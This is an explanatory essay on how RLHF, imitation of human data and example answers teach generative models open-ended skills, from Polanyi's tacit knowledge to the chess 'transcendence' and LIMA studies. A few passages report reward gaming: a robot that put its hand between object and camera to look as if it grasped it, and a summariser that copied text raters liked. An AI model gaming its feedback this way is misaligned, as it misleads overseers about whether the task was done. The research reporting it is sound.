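# What human feedback can and cannot teach generative models about open-ended tasks

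## Open-ended tasks and the three ways people teach a model

A generative model is a computer program trained on many examples to produce text, images, sound or movement. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar kind. People teach these models in three ways. First, they train the model to predict existing human work, mostly text and images. Second, they write instructions and example answers for the model to imitate. Third, they judge what the model produces, usually by picking the better of two attempts. Engineers call these judgements human feedback, and the standard way to train on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

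Teaching a model is simplest when its answers can be checked against an answer key, as in long division. There is no answer key for writing funny jokes, and it is not obvious that any of the three ways of teaching can make up for the lack of one.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

A well-defined task is one whose result a person or a program can check against a fixed standard. Proving a theorem is the clearest example, because software can check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Most textbook exercises are also well-defined. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), a guide for science teachers, lists converting units and solving an equation for x. A well-defined task can have many acceptable answers. A theorem can have dozens of proofs, for example, and all of them can be checked against the same standard.

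An open-ended task has many acceptable results and no complete written standard of success. Writing a good joke is one example. People can offer advice about jokes (keep it short, put the surprise last), but a joke can follow all of it and still not be funny. Lambert (2026) gives a similar example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and he prints both poems and asks the reader which is better. He contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which people can answer without relying on taste.

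Most of what people ask of a model falls between a proof, which can be checked, and a joke, which is a matter of taste. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* notes that people want stories to be inventive, informative text to be true, and code to run. A single request often combines such demands. An editor can check every sentence of a summary against the original, but deciding what to leave out takes judgement. A program can pass all its tests and still be very hard to maintain. Even mathematics and science have an open-ended part. A proof checker can certify a proof but cannot pick out which theorems are worth proving. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi held that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea to start an inquiry.

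Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in his 1973 paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization". He found this encouraging because, without a sharp boundary, he saw no reason to think that machines would need some unknown new technique to solve ill-structured problems. His optimism is easier to share if people can state what they know about such problems, but Polanyi had already given reasons to doubt that they can.

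### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that we can't put into words is usually called tacit knowledge. His fullest short argument for it is an earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962). A cyclist, he wrote there, keeps her balance without being able to say how, and she may go on cycling happily with an entirely wrong theory of it. Similarly, most people would recognise a friend at a glance, though any description of the friend would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from 550 slides of eyes, lips and chins, and even then used the picture only as one clue among others.

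Polanyi argues that a skilled person attends to the whole (the ride, the face) while relying on many details she does not attend to. If she shifts her attention to the details, she performs worse. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball fails to make the stroke. She can't list the details because she knows them only through what they contribute to the whole.

Teachers can pass on skills that they cannot fully put into words, but Polanyi argues that this works only because the pupil fills in what the teacher leaves out. Even when a teacher points at an example and names it, the learner has to bridge a gap by "an intelligent effort". Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they cannot use that knowledge until they have learned to apply it at the bedside, and they learn to diagnose by practising under a teacher. Tacit knowledge can therefore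 be taught through examples, practice and correction, with words as a help.

Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi's theory fits some of his cases better than others and that Polanyi was wrong to see one pattern in all of them. If balancing a bicycle and spotting a promising hypothesis are tacit in different ways, then success in teaching a machine the first is only weak evidence that it can be taught the second.

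*The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) describes how learners move from rules to intuition. It summarises work by Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician at Berkeley, and his brother Hubert. A novice driver follows rules that need no experience, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer needle reaches ten. An advanced beginner shifts when the engine sounds as if it is racing, a sound that no list of features captures. A competent driver notices more details than she can handle and has to choose which to attend to. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a curve too fast but must still decide what to do. An expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

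The later stages of learning a skill depend on examples. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) write in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* that no rule explains how to notice the smell of burning olive oil. A cook learns to notice it by being there when oil burns. They add that experienced cooks who are not also teachers often find it hard to break a familiar dish into steps for a beginner.

Dreyfus's most striking evidence comes from chess. He and his colleagues had the international master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This was one player in one series of games, and Dreyfus gives no scores. The result suggests that very strong play is possible with little or no deliberate calculation, but it is much weaker evidence about what replaces the calculation. Rousse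 and Dreyfus also acknowledge that opponents, including the researchers Montero and Ericsson, reject the idea that elite skills are continuous with everyday ones like driving.

Dreyfus compares the novice to a computer following a program. In traditional programming, a computer could only be a novice, because someone had to write the rules it followed. If experts no longer use the rules and can't reconstruct them, nobody can write the program. This leaves open whether a machine could learn as the medical student does, from cases and a teacher's reactions.

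### The backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried something close to this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), with a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward, and a programmer has to write the formula for that reward. The researchers replaced the formula with a person's choices.

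Hopper began by moving at random. From time to time the software showed a person two clips of its movements, each one to two seconds long. The person could choose the clip that looked more like a backflip, call it a tie or decline to compare. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices and could then score any stretch of movement. Hopper practised to raise its score. Meanwhile the software kept sending the person new pairs, favouring those on which several versions of the reward model disagreed.

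About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and do it again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice during that time. The method is practical because the person judges only a tiny fraction of the attempts and the reward model judges the rest. Paul Christiano later recalled, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations.

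This looked like an answer to Polanyi because Hopper learned to do a backflip without anyone describing or demonstrating one. Nobody could have demonstrated it, since no human has a body like Hopper's. Christiano and colleagues were explicitly after tasks where people can only recognise the behaviour they want. A person recognised the behaviour, and the machine worked out how to produce it by trial and error, where Polanyi had relied on the pupil's intelligent effort.

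People also had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played the same volley over and over.

But a backflip is a mild case of tacit knowledge. OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a reward formula for it by hand, a few lines of code that rewarded backward rotation and height, among other things. The resulting flip worked, though they found it much less elegant than the one taught by comparisons. The experiment shows that people can teach a skill without writing down its rules, and can get a better result that way, but not that the rules were impossible to write. The researchers also made the backflip comparisons themselves and judged the outcome by eye. Their other tests give firmer evidence. On eight simulated robotics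 tasks that already had a written reward, training on about 700 comparisons per task, mostly from contractors new to the work, did nearly as well as training on the reward itself.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported a harder skill, with a Hopper that learned to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. Comparisons can only teach what the reward model can represent, and nobody can count rotations from a single instant, so the reward model had to take in a whole stretch of movement. A version that scored each instant separately failed.

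This approach assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The assumption is plausible for jokes, since far more people can laugh at a good joke than can write one. It fails for a bare yes-or-no question, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it. It also fails when the judge can't see what happened. For example, OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

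### From the robot to the chatbot

In 2019 OpenAI applied the same idea to text, using 60,000 human judgements to train a language model to summarise (*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, 2019). The company had asked its raters only to make sure that the summaries were accurate. The raters preferred sentences copied whole from the original, so the model learned to copy, which was not quite what OpenAI wanted.

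Hopper started from random movement, but a modern language model has already learned a great deal by the comparison stage, because the other two ways of teaching come first. OpenAI made the following sequence standard with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

1. Engineers train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", Lambert notes, it might carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if filling out a quiz.
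2. People write or select good answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. This is fine-tuning on example answers, and InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 of them. Afterwards the model responds to a question with an answer.
3. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and a person marks which is better. Each such choice of one output over another is a comparison.
4. Engineers train a reward model on the comparisons, so that it predicts which answers people will prefer. It gives any answer a single number and stands in for the human judge.
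5. In the RLHF step itself, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point helps to stop it from finding gibberish that happens to score well.

Developers have since added many other methods. Lambert's account of recent practice includes rewards from automatic checks in mathematics and programming, and training in which one model learns from the outputs of others. Models now also write most of the example answers that people used to write, but they have replaced human comparisons less fully. Academic studies find that models' judgements work about as well as people's, yet the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

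### What would count as understanding

A model can give fluent answers after this sequence even when it is unclear whether it understands anything. A working definition that makes this testable is that a model understands a subject if it can consistently explain it, apply it, and transfer it to unfamiliar cases. For jokes, the model would have to explain why a joke works, write one that works, and do both with a type of joke that was absent from its training.

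A person or machine can pass some of the three tests and fail others. An experienced cook applies her skill and adapts it to a strange kitchen but struggles to explain it. A medical student fresh from the textbook can explain the material but struggles to apply and adapt it. It would be odd to deny that the cook understands cooking, so the definition has to include intuitive understanding, which people show through judgement and performance without stating the rules. Polanyi went further and equated tacit knowing with understanding, provided that "understanding" covers practical skill. Hopper meets the tests only in part. It could apply what it had learned but had no means of explaining anything, and the backflip demonstration did not test transfer, for example by giving it a longer leg.

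Some philosophers require more than performance of any kind. Dreyfus comes close to this view when he argues that learners get past rules only if success and failure matter to them emotionally. His evidence is a study of student nurses, which may be weak evidence about nonhuman learners.

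## Finding out what the model has learned from human-made data

Hopper could start from random movement because some random movements look slightly more like a flip than others, and a person can pick those out. Joke writing can't be taught this way from random letters, because practically no attempt would be funnier than another. Comparisons can only favour what a model already does occasionally, and in a language model most of that comes from the base model's training on human-made text. Anyone who wants to teach an open-ended skill should therefore find out how much of it the base model already has. A common argument is that the model can't be better than the people who wrote its data.

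### The imitation ceiling

A base model is trained only to give each possible next word the probability it has in human writing. A model that did this perfectly would write exactly as well as the people it imitates, so if most people write weak jokes, it would too.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a recent version of this argument. Predicting human text requires a limited number of abilities, so as models grow they learn narrower and rarer ones and draw closer to a fixed target. The paper allows exceptions, since reinforcement learning and machine-made training data can change the target. The researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton likewise stress the limits of human data. A tiny gain in average prediction can also hide a large gain in ability. For example, elementary arithmetic makes up very little of all text, but a model has to learn its rules to predict it well.

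Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, researchers report the result of an experiment after running it, while a model would have to predict that result. Training therefore continues to reward improvement well past human ability.

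Some commenters on the essay accepted this conclusion but disputed the reasoning, because the difficulty of a task doesn't determine how well a particular system will do it. Yudkowsky grants that these models will not factor large numbers. His argument implies that human ability is not a limit in principle, but it gives no evidence that a model will exceed it. If he is right, a model's ability is also harder to judge from its writing, because a model that could write better than people would still write like them by default, just as an actress playing a clumsy character makes the character's mistakes.

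AI systems have produced mathematics that no person had produced before. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that blows up in finite time. But leading models get a great deal of training besides imitation, so these results don't show what imitation can do by itself. A cleaner test needs a model trained only on human performances, in a field where we can measure how good the humans were.

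### A chess model that outplays its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran this test with chess. They took human games from the website Lichess, where every player has a numerical rating, and trained three models to predict the next move, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They gave the models each game as a line of text, without a board, the rules or anyone's rating. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

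The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, so they outplayed everyone in their training data. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

In both successes, the models beat their teachers only when a setting called temperature was low. A model learns to assign a probability to every possible next move, and at a temperature of 1 it picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely moves, and near zero the model almost always makes the most likely one.

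Zhang and colleagues prove that the ceiling argument is correct at a temperature of 1, provided that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question. With $k$ experts, a perfect imitator reproduces their average:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. The imitator's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's score.

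Lowering the temperature changes this. If the model gives answer $i$ a score $z_i$, and the highest score is $z_{\max}$, then at temperature $\tau$ it chooses answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{(z_i - z_{\max})/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j - z_{\max})/\tau}}$$

The leading answer's exponent is zero, so its term equals 1. Every other answer's exponent is negative and falls without limit as $\tau$ approaches zero, so its term vanishes. All the probability therefore goes to the answer with the most combined support among the experts, which is the answer that would win a vote. If the vote beats the best expert, sampling at some low temperature does too.

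Suppose two players face a position with one good move. Each plays it 40% of the time and otherwise blunders, but they make different blunders. A model that learns the average of the two gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the good move as often as either player does. At a temperature near zero, it plays the good move almost every time.

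### When a vote helps

If five experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the majority is right about 84% of the time. All five are right 17% of the time, exactly four 36%, and exactly three 31%. With 101 such experts, the majority would almost never be wrong.

Now suppose the five learned from the same faulty textbook and always give the same answers. Each is still right 70% of the time, so the vote is too. A vote can even lower accuracy when the experts are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

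For the chess model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is the expected pattern if weak players mostly play reasonably and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

The failure at 1500 also fits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data with the higher caps. This evidence is modest because it rests on three sets of games and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. The researchers also say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any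 human expert.

### Three routes past the best expert

Voting works when many people have answered the same question. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this route skill denoising and describe two others. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the people who know that subject would. In skill generalisation, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

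To separate the three, they built an imaginary world of about 25,000 people, places and things, linked by some 54,500 facts such as who governs which country. Because every name was invented, the model could not have been trained on the facts before. Simulated experts, each with partial knowledge of this world, wrote paragraphs about it. The researchers trained a small language model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete facts.

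In the denoising experiment, each expert had a random 20% of the facts right and the rest wrong. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but stayed close to the experts' own level at a temperature of 1. A vote among experts who are usually wrong can succeed here because about 20 of them agree on the truth, while the other 80 scatter over many different errors. This required data from many experts whose errors were unrelated.

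To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave the experts different specialities. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the world. It did better the more closely the experts kept to subjects they knew. The data therefore needed varied specialists who wrote more about what they understood than about what they did not. Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as they write about the subject less than the specialists do.

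Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that this can go wrong on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the people who write most are often the least accurate. He also sets a stricter standard than beating the best all-round expert. The model must beat whoever is best at each question, which selection can't do because it can at most reproduce that person's answer.

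A model can generalise to answers that no single expert knew, but this proved much harder. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that joined two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received. One expert knew who wrote the film and another knew who had won which award, but nobody knew both. To show the model how facts combine, the training data included up to 80,000 joined facts from within a single expert's area. With all of them, the model answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with about 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. Accuracy passed 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate step (the screenwriter's name) before answering. Abreu and colleagues count this as selection rather than generalisation, because writing down the step turns the problem into two lookups, each of which some expert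 could have done.

They give a reason why examples of combination should help. A learner can memorise every joined fact separately, or it can store the single facts and one rule for joining them. Once there are more joined facts than single ones, the second option takes less storage, so a learner biased toward simple solutions should learn the rule. The experiment had 80,000 joined facts and 54,500 single ones, but the model still failed on about two-thirds of new questions. Either the rule is hard to learn or the bias toward simplicity is weak.

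Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, and the answers to all their questions follow from facts in the data. Uzunoglu and colleagues study scientific findings that the data make plausible but do not prove. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, then checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models made more correct discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. A birdwatcher who sees many species only once in a day has probably missed many others. Similarly, a large share of facts that appear only once suggests that many others are missing from the data, so a well-calibrated model gives more probability to statements it has never seen.

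Some of a model's plausible new statements are false. If a share $\gamma$ of them is true, the model makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood when $\gamma$ is one half, and one for every nine falsehoods when $\gamma$ is one tenth. A laboratory can test whether a chemical formula is a discovery or a falsehood, but no such test exists for an essay's interpretation of a novel.

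### What a vote does to a joke

Writers doing open-ended work often muddle a set-up, pick a clumsy word or get a fact wrong, but they mostly do so in different places. Sampling at low temperature should remove many of these errors, which may be part of why models write such clean prose. It doesn't remove errors that most writers share. If almost everyone who writes jokes explains the punchline, a model trained on those jokes will explain it too.

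The larger difficulty is that a vote works only when many people choose the same answer. A chess position usually has few good moves, and competent players tend to choose them. If a thousand people each write a joke about a goldfish, they may produce nearly a thousand different jokes, with perhaps thirty mentioning the fish's short memory. That idea wins with 3% of the vote because it is the most obvious, even if nobody thinks it is the best. A model at very low temperature would then tell the memory joke every time. Training on human judgements can also reduce variety, for partly different reasons.

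The other two routes look more promising for jokes. Selection could work if a prompt makes the model write like a professional comedian, though the people who write most in a genre are not always its best writers. Generalisation covers cases where a model combines a familiar form with a subject nobody has treated in it. Cunningham's example is a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode. Few people could write one on demand for any episode. Cunningham says that arguably no human can write one, but a good parodist probably could.

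Cunningham also thinks models can benefit because people can often judge work they could not produce. A model that accurately predicted one person's reactions to jokes could go through thousands of candidates and pick the one she would like most. A reward model does something close to this. The model could then write better jokes than she can without having better taste.

Human taste is harder for a model to surpass. Cunningham notes that human judgement sometimes defines the right answer, as with the meaning of a sentence, and there a model can at most be more consistent than people. Humour is partly similar. A model might write better than every comedian, but if no audience ever laughs at a joke, it makes little sense to call it funny.

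### Probing a base model

Asking a base model for a good joke is a poor test, because the model might respond with a list of similar requests. A better test is to write the beginning of a document in which a good joke would come next, such as a page from a well-edited joke collection.

Small changes in the prompt may greatly affect whether a model uses what it has learned. Cunningham imagines a model that has learned a pattern from records of the night sky that no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks it where Venus will be on 16 June, it will answer as an astronomer would, without using the pattern. If the prompt is an unfinished record of where Venus *was observed* on that date, the model has to predict the observation and may use the pattern. The example is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear real case. Still, it is a good reason to try several kinds of prompt before concluding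 that a model lacks a skill.

Putting a few finished examples in the prompt also helps. This does not change the model, so any success has to come from the examples together with what the model learned earlier. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained models on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, and tested whether the models could write Python programs after seeing some example functions in the prompt. Each model got 100 attempts per problem.

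The models solved a few problems, and performance improved slowly with model size, but they remained far behind models of the same design trained on web text. According to Levine and colleagues, every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions. It might also be a lucky edit, since a model with 100 attempts can try many small changes. The training data also accidentally included some later text. The main model had learned details of the Second World War and the United Nations, so the researchers can't fully rule out that it had also seen something about computers.

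Many attempts reveal skills that a single attempt would usually miss. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ each time, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. In 100 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance. The sampling temperature has to be well above zero, or all the attempts will be nearly the same. A single success among many attempts is also weak evidence of skill when guessing is easy, since any model will get a yes-or-no question right within a few tries. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts pass@k, and have used it to study whether reinforcement learning adds new skills.

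Other evidence also indicates that base models can do more than their ordinary answers show. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how answers are drawn from a base model, sampling repeatedly and using the model's own probabilities to favour likelier answers more strongly. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat it, with no further training and no automatic checker. It also kept more variety across attempts than reinforcement learning did. Karan and Du suggest that the method could work where answers are hard to check. That seems plausible for tasks in which likelier answers tend to be better, but the goldfish joke gives reason to doubt that it would work for humour.

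For jokes, a person has to read the model's attempts. A reasonable test would be to sample a few hundred jokes from the model using several prompts, mix them with jokes by human writers, and have people rate them without knowing which are which. The tester should search online for each successful joke, because a base model may have reproduced it from its training data. The test should also include a type of joke that is rare in that data, to see whether the model can write those too.

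If one attempt in fifty is good, raters can pick it out, and training on their feedback might teach the model to succeed regularly. But if several hundred attempts under varied prompts contain nothing good, raters will have little to select from, and the teacher will probably have to show the model examples of good answers.

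## Teaching with instructions, example answers and reasons

Fine-tuning on example answers, also called supervised fine-tuning, changes a model's behaviour so quickly and cheaply that many researchers suspect it teaches very little. If they are right, example answers can bring out a skill the base model already has but can't add one it lacks.

### How a model learns from an example answer

Suppose a comedian answers a prompt that asks for a joke about a goldfish. Software joins the prompt and the joke into a single text and marks where the answer begins. It then works through the joke one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token the comedian wrote slightly more likely.

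Training reduces a quantity that engineers call the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token number $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. A token the model gave a 50% probability adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one it gave 1% adds about 4.6. Training therefore concentrates on tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Pretraining uses the same formula, but fine-tuning normally leaves the prompt out of the sum, because the model should learn to write answers, not prompts.

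This loss suits a task with one right answer better than it suits joke writing. Even if the model would have written an equally good joke about the fish's bowl, the loss penalizes every departure from the comedian's joke. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran into this problem when they built InstructGPT at OpenAI. They trained their model for sixteen passes through the examples. After the first pass, it began to get worse at predicting example answers it had not trained on, but people liked its writing better after further passes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, found no correlation between how well a model predicted text and how well it wrote, and they chose the final version of their own model by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

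### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Customers of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, sent in some of the prompts, and the contractors made up others. The contractors also ranked the model's outputs for RLHF, and they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 got a prompt designed to make it follow instructions.

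Example answers account for only part of the improvement. They worked better than careful prompting, and training on comparisons then improved the model further. The small model was more likely than the large one to do what people had asked, but this doesn't mean it knew more. On a test of truthfulness, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks, and people liked the result less than the model trained on the contractors' 13,000 answers. The researchers think this is partly because the public collections favour tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification, while about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing.

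InstructGPT also did things that its examples barely covered. More than 96% of the data was in English, but the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. It could also summarise computer code and answer questions about it. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it had generalised the notion of following instructions, but their evidence is a handful of examples, not measurements. The generalisation was also incomplete. When a question rested on a false premise, the model sometimes accepted the premise, which they attribute to having few such questions in the training data. A person who understands what it means to help someone would not need many examples to learn to correct a false premise.

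Training on example answers used about 0.1% as much computing as GPT-3's original training, and the whole procedure used less than 2%. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that the method mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone.

### Style or skill

Zhou and colleagues turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

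If the hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000. They took 750 from online forums and how-to guides, including 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum, and wrote most of the rest themselves. They trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on these examples alone, without comparisons, and named the result LIMA. Crowd workers then judged its answers to 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA at least as good as GPT-4, the best model of the time, on 43% of the prompts, and at least as good as an OpenAI model trained with RLHF on 65%.

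LIMA also handled some kinds of request that its examples did not include, such as writing stand-up comedy. The researchers judged nine of 20 such answers excellent and four failures, close to the rates for kinds of request that the examples did include. In other experiments, more examples of the same kind added little, while more varied prompts and better answers helped.

These results depend on people's impressions of the answers, which can mislead. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned several base models on many of ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving.

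In one case, Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT and a model trained to imitate it how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitator's was completely wrong. A rater without expertise or much time could easily miss the imitator's errors.

The experiment supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, because imitation changed the models' style but left their abilities largely unchanged. It also weakens LIMA's evidence for the hypothesis, since LIMA's raters may have been rewarding style too. In open-ended work, training on a thousand polished essays may likewise teach a model to write essays that look better to a hurried reader but have no more substance.

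Narrow training was more successful. An imitator fine-tuned on 6,000 of ChatGPT's questions and answers, all of one factual type, answered that type of question almost as accurately as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating a stronger model broadly would take an enormous and varied set of examples, and that building a better base model is more promising.

### The shortest program that does the job

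Critics of the hypothesis objected that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that researchers can measure. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a model with parameters $\theta$, the complexity is

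$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to the model, $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is the program's length in bits, $\mathrm{score}_T$ is its average score on task $T$, and $\delta$ is the target. A program that solved school mathematics problems without a model would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and calculate. With the right model, it may need little more than a well-chosen prompt. The hypothesis then says that for many complicated tasks, access to a pretrained model makes a very short program sufficient.

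Nobody can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs of three kinds. Some contained a compressed prompt, some compressed examples on which to fine-tune the model, and some a small set of extra parameters to add to the model. Each program's length included the data in it but not the model or standard software.

On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models by themselves solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A similarly short program greatly improved a smaller model's translations from English to French. Raising the largest model's mathematics score further, to 78.4%, took a program of 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. One small model needed a program of about six gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, to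 reach its best mathematics score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on models that had gone through post-training, which is all the training that follows the base model. Less than a kilobyte was now enough for strong scores. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach abilities that the base model already had but that were hard to access.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The developers had included training problems for both of the main tests in post-training, which could explain part of the drop. Post-training also raised the small model's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it may have added new ability as well as improving access to existing ability. A short program can also lead to a lot of learning. For example, software that starts with only the rules of chess, which fit into a few kilobytes, can become a very strong player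 by playing against itself.

All the tasks also had an automatic score, which the definition requires. For joke writing, researchers would have to use people's ratings instead. They would probably find a very short program that raises the ratings, but Gudibande and colleagues' result suggests that some of the improvement would be only in style.

### Knowing a difference and not using it

The hypothesis implies that a model can have knowledge that its answers don't reflect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this by comparing the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions with what he could read from the models' internal activity. He read this activity with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

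In his main test, the models had to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The probes separated the two groups well, so the information was present inside the models, but their answers reflected it poorly. Some models tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse on average. Their sensitivity fell by 0.34 on a scale where zero is chance and negative values mean that the order is backwards.

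Post-training helped on another task. Several base models were poor at judging whether statements containing a negation were true, even though the probes could do so almost perfectly. When answering, the post-trained models used the information that the probes had detected.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a fine-tuning dataset. The models' answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but ranked chat messages backwards. A probe trained on news texts made the same mistake on the chats. The models had apparently learned to rely on a feature that indicates AI writing in news but human writing in chats.

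Laubrock considers the results for the models' representation of the text largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But some of the changes occurred before the last stages of processing, and "superficial" is a misleading word for training that can reverse a judgement. He can't share the German texts, so other researchers can fully repeat only the work on negation.

A model that writes bad jokes may still be able to tell good jokes from bad ones. If so, a few thousand examples could be enough to make it use that ability when it writes. But the examples could also lead it to rely on a feature that goes with good jokes only in the genre the examples came from.

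### Examples the model can't learn from honestly

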